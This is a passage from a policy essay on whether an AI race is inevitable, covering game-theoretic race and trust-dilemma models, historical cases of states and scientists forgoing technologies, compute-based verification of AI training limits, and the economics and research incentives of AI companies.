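Surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, because the leader can then be only as safe as its lead allows. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Teams that don't know whether a rival is close have less reason to cut precautions that far.

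Adding teams can make disaster less likely. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams but about 1 per cent for five. In most other cases, Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams. They also suggest joint projects and shared discoveries to lower enmity.

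These percentages illustrate how the factors interact and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that some team will always build the AI, which is the point in dispute about determinism. Teams can choose only how safely to build it. Studying whether rivals could agree not to build it would require a model in which they can hold back.

### When restraint is stable

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to race for a dangerous technology or hold back. Racing alone is worth 4 to a state, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 1. The table shows A's payoffs, first without the risk of catastrophe and then with 2 subtracted for that risk from every outcome in which either state races. B's payoffs follow the same pattern.

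| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff without catastrophe risk | A's payoff with catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back | Race | 1 | −1 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 0 |

Without catastrophe risk, A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back doesn't help because each state gains by breaking it.

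The shared risk makes mutual restraint stable. If B holds back, A now gets 3 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. But mutual racing is also stable, because stopping alone lowers a state's payoff from 0 to −1. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, since each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Let *q* be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold back. Restraint is worth 3*q* − (1 − *q*) to A, and racing is worth 2*q*, so A should hold back if *q* is above one half. If the catastrophe risk subtracts *d* instead of 2, and *d* is greater than 1, the threshold becomes 1/*d*, so the greater the danger A sees, the less it needs to trust B before holding back.

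Verification reduces the need for trust further. Suppose inspectors catch 80 per cent of secret racing early enough for the other state to start racing as well. Cheating on a restrained rival then yields 0.4 on average instead of 2, and a state that holds back while its rival cheats loses 0.2 instead of 1. A should now hold back if it thinks B is more than about 7 per cent likely to do the same. Inspections this good would stabilise mutual restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma, where cheating would yield 2.4 and keeping the agreement would yield 3.

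This is consistent with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous. In that model, teams have no agreement and learn how close their rivals are, whereas inspectors show whether a rival is keeping an agreement. A treaty might work best if inspections revealed violations but as little as possible about each side's progress, though the two are hard to separate in practice.

Whether two states face a trust dilemma depends on what their leaders believe. If A's leaders think catastrophe is unlikely, they will race, and B's best reply is to race too. A's leaders may also race because they think the danger comes mostly from careless rivals. If A trusts its own precautions and so expects to lose only 0.5 by racing alone, racing alone is worth 3.5, which is more than mutual restraint is worth. Careful AI companies can persuade themselves to race by the same reasoning.

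The result also depends on the assumption that one racer is as dangerous as two. Suppose one racer subtracts 2 from everyone's payoff but two subtract 3.5, perhaps because each cuts precautions to stay ahead. Even if its rival races, a state then does better to hold back, which gives it −1, than to race too, which gives it −1.5.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions that might persuade the United States to race: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. Under these assumptions, a rival that expects to lose has a reason to attack before the system is finished. They also warn that the winner could lose control of the AI and that the race could undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that cooperation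 is preferable and achievable.

Their argument is persuasive to someone who accepts those assumptions, but less so to a leader who expects superintelligence to bring large but gradual benefits, or who thinks controlling it will be easy. Such a leader may still be in a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Neither argument requires states to be altruistic, but both require leaders to take the danger seriously and be able to believe each other.

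Dafoe also puts great weight on coordination. He argues that if states could coordinate globally, they could restrict even imperfectly aligned AI to safe uses. Without coordination, AI that obeyed its owners might still serve great powers in conflict. So although Dafoe explains how competition constrains societies' choices, he does not regard that competition as fixed.

### Are the United States and China in the same race?

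US government documents often describe AI development as a race with China. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race".

The Chinese government's stated priorities are different. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life, and sets targets for how widely people use it. But Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that the company was working towards superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has long described general intelligence as his goal. The US and Chinese governments still used different language in September 2026, when they agreed to talks that Washington called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue"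 and Beijing called an "AI Dialogue".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, called the supposed race to superintelligence "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. He sees little evidence that China's leaders are pursuing such a race, and argues that talking as if they were could help start one. The public record mostly supports his account of their stated aims, but governments can conceal a programme or change their minds. The United States and China also compete over chips, markets and military uses of AI, whatever their leaders think about superintelligence.

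If China is mainly trying to put AI to use, the United States could slow its work on superintelligence without China building it first. If China would speed up when the United States slowed down, the usual argument for racing is stronger. American officials cannot tell which is true from how fast Chinese models improve, because better models help both with putting AI to use and with building superintelligence.

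States can badly misjudge their opponents, as happened with the atomic bomb. Many scientists joined the American project because they feared a German bomb. Allied investigators didn't find strong evidence until late 1944 that Germany had long since given up trying to build one, and by then the American project was far enough along to continue without that threat.

Talk of a race can start one by destroying trust. Suppose both states in the trust dilemma think there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will hold back, so both hold back. If speeches and leaked plans reduce A's estimate to 40 per cent, A starts to race. B sees this and races as well, and A's leaders take B's response as proof that they were right. Dafoe's vicarious selection works the same way when the threat is imaginary, because leaders respond to the competition they expect. A race could do more damage than making AI programmes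 less careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that it would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Something similar happened with long-range missiles. In his 1960 presidential campaign John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful. The United States still went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built more than a thousand of its own. Fear of a gap was only one cause of the build-up, which continued despite accurate information because the budgets, factories and military plans were already in place.

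## Technologies that were delayed or given up

Despite competitive pressure, states have left some powerful weapons unbuilt, and scientists have sometimes stopped promising research. Strict determinists have to explain these cases, and they often can, because the technology may never have worked or nobody may have wanted it. A missing technology is evidence against inevitability only if it was feasible and someone able to develop it was tempted to do so but chose not to.

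### Collecting the cases

Matthijs Maas began the largest survey of such cases and described it in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog. He defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. He had gathered about 160 candidate cases and said many needed much more analysis. He also rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how far it might carry over to AI, but called these ratings subjective.

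Several of his candidates fail the test. People wove cloth for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. This suggests that legal risk can deter investment, but nobody had decided that England was better off without mechanised sawmills.

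AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* (2023) looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. This excludes technologies that people dropped because of cost. The group's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023), contains only three cases that it has investigated: nuclear power, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

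Rick Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from three cases in a post later retitled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* He estimates that geoengineering could prevent $1–10 trillion of damage a year for $1–10 billion, yet climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines might have made the vaccines available more than a month earlier, but the first such trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Safety rules raised the cost of building a nuclear plant in the United States about tenfold.

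The nuclear case also shows how restraint can reinforce itself. The cost of a new technology usually falls by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. If that fraction is 20 per cent, ten doublings reduce the cost to 11 per cent of its starting level, but two doublings reduce it only to 64 per cent. By limiting construction from about 1970, regulators and protesters also limited what engineers could learn from it, and nuclear power remained expensive while its rivals became cheaper. No American reactor ordered after 1978 started up until 2023. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses nuclear power as a precedent for regulation that stops progress in one industry while the rest of society continues to develop.

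Korzekwa's main doubt is whether the companies and regulators had a strong incentive to move faster. Society would have gained enormously from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer and Moderna could not have collected most of that gain. Regulators had even less reason to hurry, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for delaying something useful. These cases are therefore better evidence that governments can give up large public benefits than that companies will give up large profits.

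Two of the three restraints have since weakened. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025, and that year a British government agency committed about £57 million to geoengineering research, including small outdoor experiments.

### Eight cases judged by the same test

The table applies the test to eight technologies more closely related to catastrophic risk. The entries under "Tempting?" refer to the people or governments that held back.

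| Technology | Feasible? | Tempting? | Who chose? | How long has it held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, for an industrial state | Very | About 20 governments, some under pressure | Decades in most cases, though nine states are armed |
| Radiological weapons | Yes, but awkward to use | Slightly | American, British and Soviet governments | More than half a century |
| Weather modification in war | Doubtful | Slightly | The United States, then most large powers by treaty | Since 1972 |
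| Biological weapons | Yes | Moderately | The United States, then most states by treaty | Since 1969 for the United States; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Very | Biologists | Under a year for the full moratorium |
| Human reproductive cloning | Probably, at great risk to the child | Slightly | Governments and scientists | Since 1997, with no confirmed birth |
| Heritable genome editing | Yes, but not safely | Moderately | Governments and scientists | One known breach, in 2018 |
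| Mirror bacteria | Not yet | Slightly | Biologists | Since 2024 |

None of the eight is a perfect example. Nuclear weapons come closest, because many governments could have built them and had strong reasons to.

### Nuclear weapons

Maas writes that most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered ended without a bomb. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored the idea and ten that acquired deliverable weapons, so 21, or about two-thirds, stopped short. But only 16 of the 31 launched a weapons programme (17 according to another summary of the same paper), and only about 40 per cent of those failed to acquire weapons. By these figures, most programmes ended without a bomb only if a few exploratory studies count as a programme.

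Some of the 21 countries did not have a free choice. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their nuclear weapons programs. Sweden is a better example of restraint because it had the industry and the scientists to build a bomb, worked on one for years, and gave it up in the 1960s after a long political argument.

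South Africa went further and gave up weapons it had already built. It destroyed its small arsenal in 1991 and announced it in 1993, according to NTI's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection*. People often mention Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan alongside South Africa because they returned the Soviet warheads left on their territory. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) does not count them as nuclear powers because they never had operational control of those warheads.

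Forecasts are a useful check on hindsight because they show that well-informed people expected far less restraint in building nuclear weapons than countries showed. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the CIA predicted that ten more countries had the potential and the incentives to build one. According to an article on Bunk, an American history site, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea went on to build one. President Kennedy's fear in 1963 that nuclear weapons would spread rapidly had also proved exaggerated.

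Policy accounts for part of the difference. A country that builds civil reactors learns much of what it needs for a bomb, but *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that nuclear power rarely spreads nuclear weapons, because a civil programme also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. These effects came largely from governments that had worried about proliferation since 1945 and acted to prevent it, so the forecast that reactors would lead to bombs was partly self-defeating.

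The same governments failed to prevent the nuclear arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the years just after the Second World War as a brief period in which ambitious plans for international control were politically possible. In 1946 the United States proposed placing dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union would not accept a plan that let the Americans keep their bombs until controls were working. The restraint that followed limited the number of nuclear-armed states. That lowers the risk of nuclear war, but two of them still have thousands of warheads each.

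### Radiological and weather weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The US Army tested such weapons in Utah between 1949 and 1952, and Britain and the Soviet Union also looked into them, but all three countries gave them up. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty to ban them in 1979, but the negotiations failed.

Military planners had practical reasons to lose interest in radiological weapons. The radioactive material decays in storage and endangers the people who handle it, and a state with the reactors to make it in quantity can make atomic bombs instead. The case shows that states can forgo a weapon for decades without a treaty, although they gave up very little by forgoing this one.

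From 1967 to 1972 the United States used weather modification as a weapon, seeding clouds over Laos and Vietnam to lengthen the monsoon and wash out enemy supply routes. The operation caused an outcry when it became public, and in 1976 the United Nations adopted the ENMOD Convention, which bans hostile environmental modification with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. Cremer and Kemp cite the treaty as evidence against technological determinism and write that it seems to have curtailed further research.

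Weather warfare is a fairly weak example of states giving up a technology. The United States stopped seeding clouds over supply roads in the Vietnam War four years before the United Nations adopted the convention against hostile weather modification, so the treaty confirmed a decision already made. Nobody could show that the seeding had much effect, and the military could bomb the roads instead. States also gave up only a military use of the technology and continued to develop it. The convention allows peaceful weather modification, and China, the United Arab Emirates and several American states still seed clouds for rain.

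Maas lists other exotic weapons that the United States abandoned, and governments returned to two of them decades later. American engineers ground-tested engines for a nuclear-powered cruise missile before the government cancelled the project in 1964. Russia announced a missile of this kind in 2018 and said in October 2025 that one had flown 14,000 kilometres. The United States cancelled Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for missile interceptors in orbit, in the early 1990s. President Trump ordered work on space-based interceptors again in 2025.

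### Biological weapons

In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, although the United States had developed several and tested them over large areas of sea. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might give poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons.

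The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

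The convention had no inspectors, and it still has none in 2026. Negotiators worked for years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials have said in recent reports that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes.

The American decision is a real case of restraint, and most countries seem to have kept to the treaty. But the Soviet violation shows that a ban can look successful for almost twenty years while a major power ignores it.

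### Biologists who stopped their own research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Some worried that a bacterium carrying the wrong genes might spread disease or cancer. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows they all did. In February 1975, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume under graded safety precautions. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, when the feared harms had not appeared.

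Recombinant DNA was feasible and very tempting, and it soon led to human insulin made by bacteria and to a new industry. Scientists still chose to pause some of the research, without a treaty, and used the time to agree on safeguards at the Asilomar conference. However, the full moratorium lasted only about seven months, and everybody involved expected the research to continue. Asilomar is good evidence that a small research community can delay a technology and shape how people use it, but not that the same community could have given it up.

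In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect them. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed they were safe. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project.

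Nobody has built a mirror bacterium as of 2026, and the 2024 group thought it would take at least a decade. The case fails the feasibility test for now, but it is a rare attempt to stop a dangerous technology before anyone can make it. Korzekwa finds that scientists have the most influence at this stage, because policymakers defer to them and a few prestigious people can set the norms of a small field. The same influence can also end a taboo. After a prominent scientist broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

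### Cloning and genome editing

In 1997, Scottish scientists announced Dolly, the first sheep cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned human cloning. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person is probably possible, but there is no confirmed case. Most pregnancies with cloned animals fail, and few people want a genetic copy of themselves when other fertility treatments exist.

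Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. It is easier than cloning and more attractive, because it might prevent serious genetic disease. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No one has credibly reported another such birth since.

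The ban on genome editing has therefore survived a breach, but a ban on a danger that can spread by itself might not. The ban on genome editing is also under pressure from American start-ups, which raised money in 2025 to study embryo editing. That year, three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium. If it worked, the moratorium would delay embryo editing for the sake of safety but leave open whether to restrain it permanently.

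### Choice, cost and failure

A sceptic can say that many of these technologies did not work well enough. The electric car is the most disputed example. Maas says that electric cars held as much of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then declined because buyers came to see petrol engines as more masculine and better suited to touring. Critics answer that batteries of the time stored too little energy, and that battery energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone.

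Both explanations may contain some truth, because electric cars got their feminine image partly from their short range and from needing no hand crank. But the critics are right that we can learn little about restraint from this case, since no one decided against electric cars because of the harm they might do.

The same objection applies to much of the table. It rules out radiological weapons as an example, seriously weakens the case of weather modification, and counts to some extent against cloning. It doesn't explain Sweden's decision, South Africa's disarmament or the Asilomar moratorium, all of which involved technology that worked or very probably would have. Nor does it fully explain the American decision on biological weapons, since the Soviet Union thought the same technology worth employing tens of thousands of people. Maas adds that historians may make the opposite mistake, because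 when a state gives up a weapon for moral or political reasons, people later tend to assume that it could never have worked.

### Substitutes and slow advantages

Matthew Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize accept that societies sometimes hold back a technology, but they think this happens only when societies lose little by doing so. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams did much the same job, and they give human cloning little weight as a counterexample because its benefits would arrive slowly. They expect controls to fail when a technology is unique and quickly useful. Catholic monarchs could not contain the printing press. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up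 within about five years.

Most of the eight cases fit the idea that people give up a technology when they have a substitute for it. Armies that gave up radiological weapons had atomic bombs. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead of edited, and chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules without mirror bacteria. Biologists had no substitute for recombinant DNA, and they resumed work on it within months.

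Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as a technology that states could not resist, because no conventional weapon is nearly as powerful. But only ten countries have ever built them, and about twice as many looked into it and stopped. Many of those that stopped had a political substitute in the form of a promise from an ally, such as the United States, to defend them with its own nuclear weapons. This supports the claim about substitutes but undermines the claim that people cannot control the outcome, because governments created this substitute by treaty, partly to stop the bomb from spreading.

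The technologies that escaped control offered a large advantage, but they were also easy to copy. A smuggler needed only the drawings of a machine, and anyone could copy encryption software for free. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which cannot be copied. Ease of copying may therefore explain the failed controls just as well as the size of the advantage does.

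### Forgotten cases and hidden violations

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that exist and the treaties that failed more readily than the designs that were never built. One such design was Edward Teller's proposed bomb, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Other decisions to hold back left no record.

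A list of cases of restraint, like a list of simultaneous inventions, cannot show how common such cases are. Hidden violations also make the record look better than it is. For example, a researcher compiling the list in 1985 might have counted biological weapons as a success. Restraint could still end in every case in the table, as it did with American orbital interceptors.

These problems affect the nuclear record least, because researchers have tried to count every country that considered a bomb, including those that went ahead. Most governments that considered nuclear weapons did without them, but enough built them that the world has had nuclear arsenals for eighty years.

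Researchers have also studied why restraint succeeds. *Efficacy of AI Activism* examines six cases in which protesters opposed a technology or its use. It estimates that protest added 30 to 60 percentage points to the chance that a major geoengineering experiment would be cancelled, but only 1 to 15 to the chance that Sweden would give up its nuclear weapons programme. The estimates rest on a few hours' research per case by an author who had joined protests against AI. The pattern is still plausible, because a university experiment has less powerful backers than a defence ministry's weapons programme.

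### How AI compares

Maas identifies several features that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own: a long development period with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He finds these features missing or weak in AI and concludes that restraint would be harder there, though not impossible.

A technology can be harder to give up when its intermediate products make money. An unfinished atomic bomb earns nothing, so a government can cancel the project without bankrupting a company. AI companies, by contrast, sell each generation of models and use the prospect of sales to raise money for the next. Civil nuclear power shows that restraint is sometimes possible even when by-products are profitable. States risked losing the benefits of their reactors if they pursued weapons, and inspectors could monitor the reactors. But reactor fuel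 needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas the model an AI company sells may itself be the dangerous system.

In the early 1990s the US defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. DARPA could end the programme alone because it controlled the budget. No single institution could now stop the development of the most advanced AI models in this way, because competing companies in at least two countries fund them.

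**Public aversion.** The geographer Thomas Dekeyser has written a history of people who refused machines, from medieval monks to seventeenth-century weavers who burned looms. GEO's interview about the book, *Why refusing AI is a fight for the soul*, mentions opposition to data centres and resignations at AI companies as recent parallels. Korzekwa expects social norms to matter for AI too, but he doubts that a taboo could work as it did for geoengineering, because thousands of people have already built careers in AI. He also points out that two badly run nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, while a single AI system might endanger everyone. A ban on AI as successful as the one on nuclear weapons, which ten countries did not observe, could therefore fail completely.

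Verification looks easier for AI than Maas's list suggests, at least for now. RAND, an American research organisation, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Training an advanced model takes scarce equipment, as making a nuclear bomb does, but the finished model is software that people can copy as easily as an encryption program.

Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how long the first part will remain true. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had no part in the Mechanize essay. A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the chips' total computing power. Governments could therefore require owners to keep large groups of chips in monitored sites, ban training above a set amount of computation, and let foreign inspectors check compliance. He cites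 the intrusive inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

He thinks this opportunity may be closing. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability. Published estimates of the reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips today and inspectors can find any group larger than 100, the model could be trained undetected after a little over six years at the lowest rate, or less than two at the highest, assuming that training takes as long as it would today. A lasting ban on training would therefore also have to limit some research, which is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips.

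Restraint becomes harder still once someone has trained a dangerous model. South Africa gave up its nuclear bombs after building them, and it could show inspectors where they had been and account for their uranium. The largest openly published AI models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a few chips are enough to run one. Peter Barnett says that nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model has been deleted. Other states may therefore be unable to trust a country that says it has given up an AI system it built.

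## Economic incentives and the direction of AI research

Because AI companies rely on sales and investors to pay for their research, the hope of profit also influences what kind of AI they build. People who think the direction is already fixed argue that buyers will always come to prefer AI that replaces workers over AI that assists them. But economists have found that temporary incentives can permanently change the direction of research, though they studied clean energy rather than AI.

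### How much money is at stake

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their planned investment for the whole year at $720–740 billion. Most of the increase pays for data centres and the chips inside them.

Three of the four companies had negative cash flow that quarter, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. When the four published their results, they lost $900 billion of market value in a day, partly because investors doubted that the spending would be profitable. But sales are also growing quickly. Google's cloud computing revenue more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion for the quarter.

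Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports revenue of $33.24 billion and a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The net loss is a poor guide to the business, because $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion lost in the first half of the year was an accounting charge caused by a rise in the company's own valuation. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives an operating loss of only $693 million.

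Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing. That is much more than its losses and about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. In November 2026 it raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering. On the first day of trading, its market value was around $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

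### What investors have to expect

The consultancy Bain estimates that the AI industry needs $6 trillion of annual revenue by 2031 to justify its data centres, according to ITPro's *Here's how AI could pay for itself*. Bain expects annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion, and cloud companies' capital spending is usually about a quarter of their revenue. Existing kinds of AI service might supply $1.8 trillion of the total, so the other $4.2 trillion would have to come from newer products such as robots and AI for drug discovery.

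Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia, expects the United States to invest about $9 trillion in AI between 2025 and 2032. To earn a 10 per cent return on that, the American AI sector would need about $3.55 trillion of annual revenue by 2032, according to Emirates 24/7's *The $30 trillion AI question*. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need between $345 billion and $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its earlier valuation of $965 billion. Investors have since bought in at about twice that valuation, so they presumably expect more revenue, higher margins or both.

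None of these is a forecast, and investors could lose their money, as many did when American railway companies went bankrupt after the Panic of 1873. But the trains kept running, and a crash in AI would similarly leave behind data centres that someone could use cheaply. Such a crash might slow research without changing its direction.

The revenue that investors need doesn't strictly require replacing workers, but replacement is attractive because it could bring in the same amount from far fewer sales. Marin Ivezic, a consultant, calculates that AI must earn $2.5 trillion a year, which he equates with replacing 250 million jobs that cost $100,000 each, or with equivalent productivity gains. TechRadar's *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem* reports the figures without mentioning that they match only if AI companies collect a tenth of each salary. An AI assistant sold at that price, $10,000 a year,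 would need 250 million users. A system that replaced a worker might sell for half the salary, and would then need only 50 million sales.

Anthropic's prospectus can support a strategy of either assisting workers or replacing them. According to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*, the prospectus values the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion a year and describes the near-term opportunity as making them more productive. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Fortune (2026) that Claude arguably replaces human work from end to end, so its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". Anthropic charges mainly by use, so a system that works alone for hours brings in more money than one that waits for a person's next question, because it uses more computing.

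The expectation that AI will take over AI research is the one that matters most for existential risk. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind, called this self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) considers self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan and finds that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

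Investors do not have complete control, though. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the law requires the company to balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose, and a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised after the sale to take as long as necessary over safety and not to bend to business pressure. The founders' votes make that promise more credible, but Anthropic is still bound by its computing contracts. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own.

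### How rewards direct research

The theory of directed technical change holds that researchers choose which technology to improve partly by comparing the rewards. Three effects determine which technology pays better:

- The *price effect* favours technologies that produce scarce, expensive goods, because each improvement yields something more valuable.
- The *market-size effect* favours technologies with many users, because an inventor can sell the same improvement more often.
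- Past research favours the technology that is already ahead, because its researchers can build on better knowledge and tools.

Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found evidence for the market-size effect in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004). As the American population aged, companies introduced more new drugs for the patient groups that were growing.

Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous (2012) applied the theory to pollution in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. In their model, researchers can improve either a clean source of energy or a dirty one. Let *A*꜀ and *A*_d be the productivity of the clean and dirty technologies. If researchers are equally likely to succeed at both, and ignoring a small correction for progress within the current period,

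reward for clean research / reward for dirty research = (*A*꜀ / *A*_d)^((1 − *α*)(*ε* − 1)).

Here *α* is the share of machines in production costs, and *ε* measures how readily buyers switch between clean and dirty energy when prices change. The price effect and the advantage of past research roughly cancel, which leaves the market-size effect. When *ε* is above 1, the more productive technology has the larger market and therefore attracts the research, so its lead grows, which is a form of path dependence.

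Suppose dirty technology starts with a productivity of 100 and clean technology with 50. If *α* is one third and *ε* is 2.5, the exponent is 1 and clean research earns half as much as dirty research. All researchers therefore work on dirty technology and improve it by 5 per cent a year. A subsidy that slightly more than doubles the reward for clean research moves them all to clean technology, which then improves by 5 per cent a year while dirty technology stays at 100. After 15 years clean technology is more productive, and the government can end the subsidy without researchers returning to dirty technology.

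| When the subsidy starts | Dirty productivity | Clean productivity | Initial subsidy (slightly above) | Years until it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 50 | 100% | 15 |
| In 10 years | 163 | 50 | 226% | 25 |
| In 20 years | 265 | 50 | 431% | 35 |

Waiting makes the policy more expensive and means it has to last longer. In this example, a tax of about 32 per cent on dirty energy would be enough to redirect research without any subsidy, because it doubles the relative market for clean energy. A 15 per cent tax would reduce the necessary subsidy to about 41 per cent. Acemoglu and his co-authors recommend combining a tax with a subsidy, because the tax also reduces pollution immediately, but relying on it alone to redirect research would cost more.

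The result depends heavily on *ε*. If clean and dirty energy are poor substitutes, growth in clean energy also increases demand for dirty energy, and a temporary policy cannot prevent an environmental disaster. The main mechanism seems to work, at least in the car industry. Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied patents from 80 countries in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). They found that companies facing higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Companies with a history of clean research also tended to continue it.

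### What solar power shows about AI

Solar power is a well-known case of public money making an alternative technology competitive. Drago uses it as a model for developing a different kind of AI, arguing that governments and investors supported renewable energy until it could compete.

The first important buyer of solar cells was the American space programme, which needed power in orbit and could pay almost any price. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels on a large scale in 1994. In 2000 Germany guaranteed some panel owners about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, several times the market price. German electricity customers paid for this through a surcharge for all renewables, which exceeded €20 billion a year by the mid-2010s. Chinese manufacturers, helped by local governments and state banks, then built factories large enough to supply the new market cheaply.

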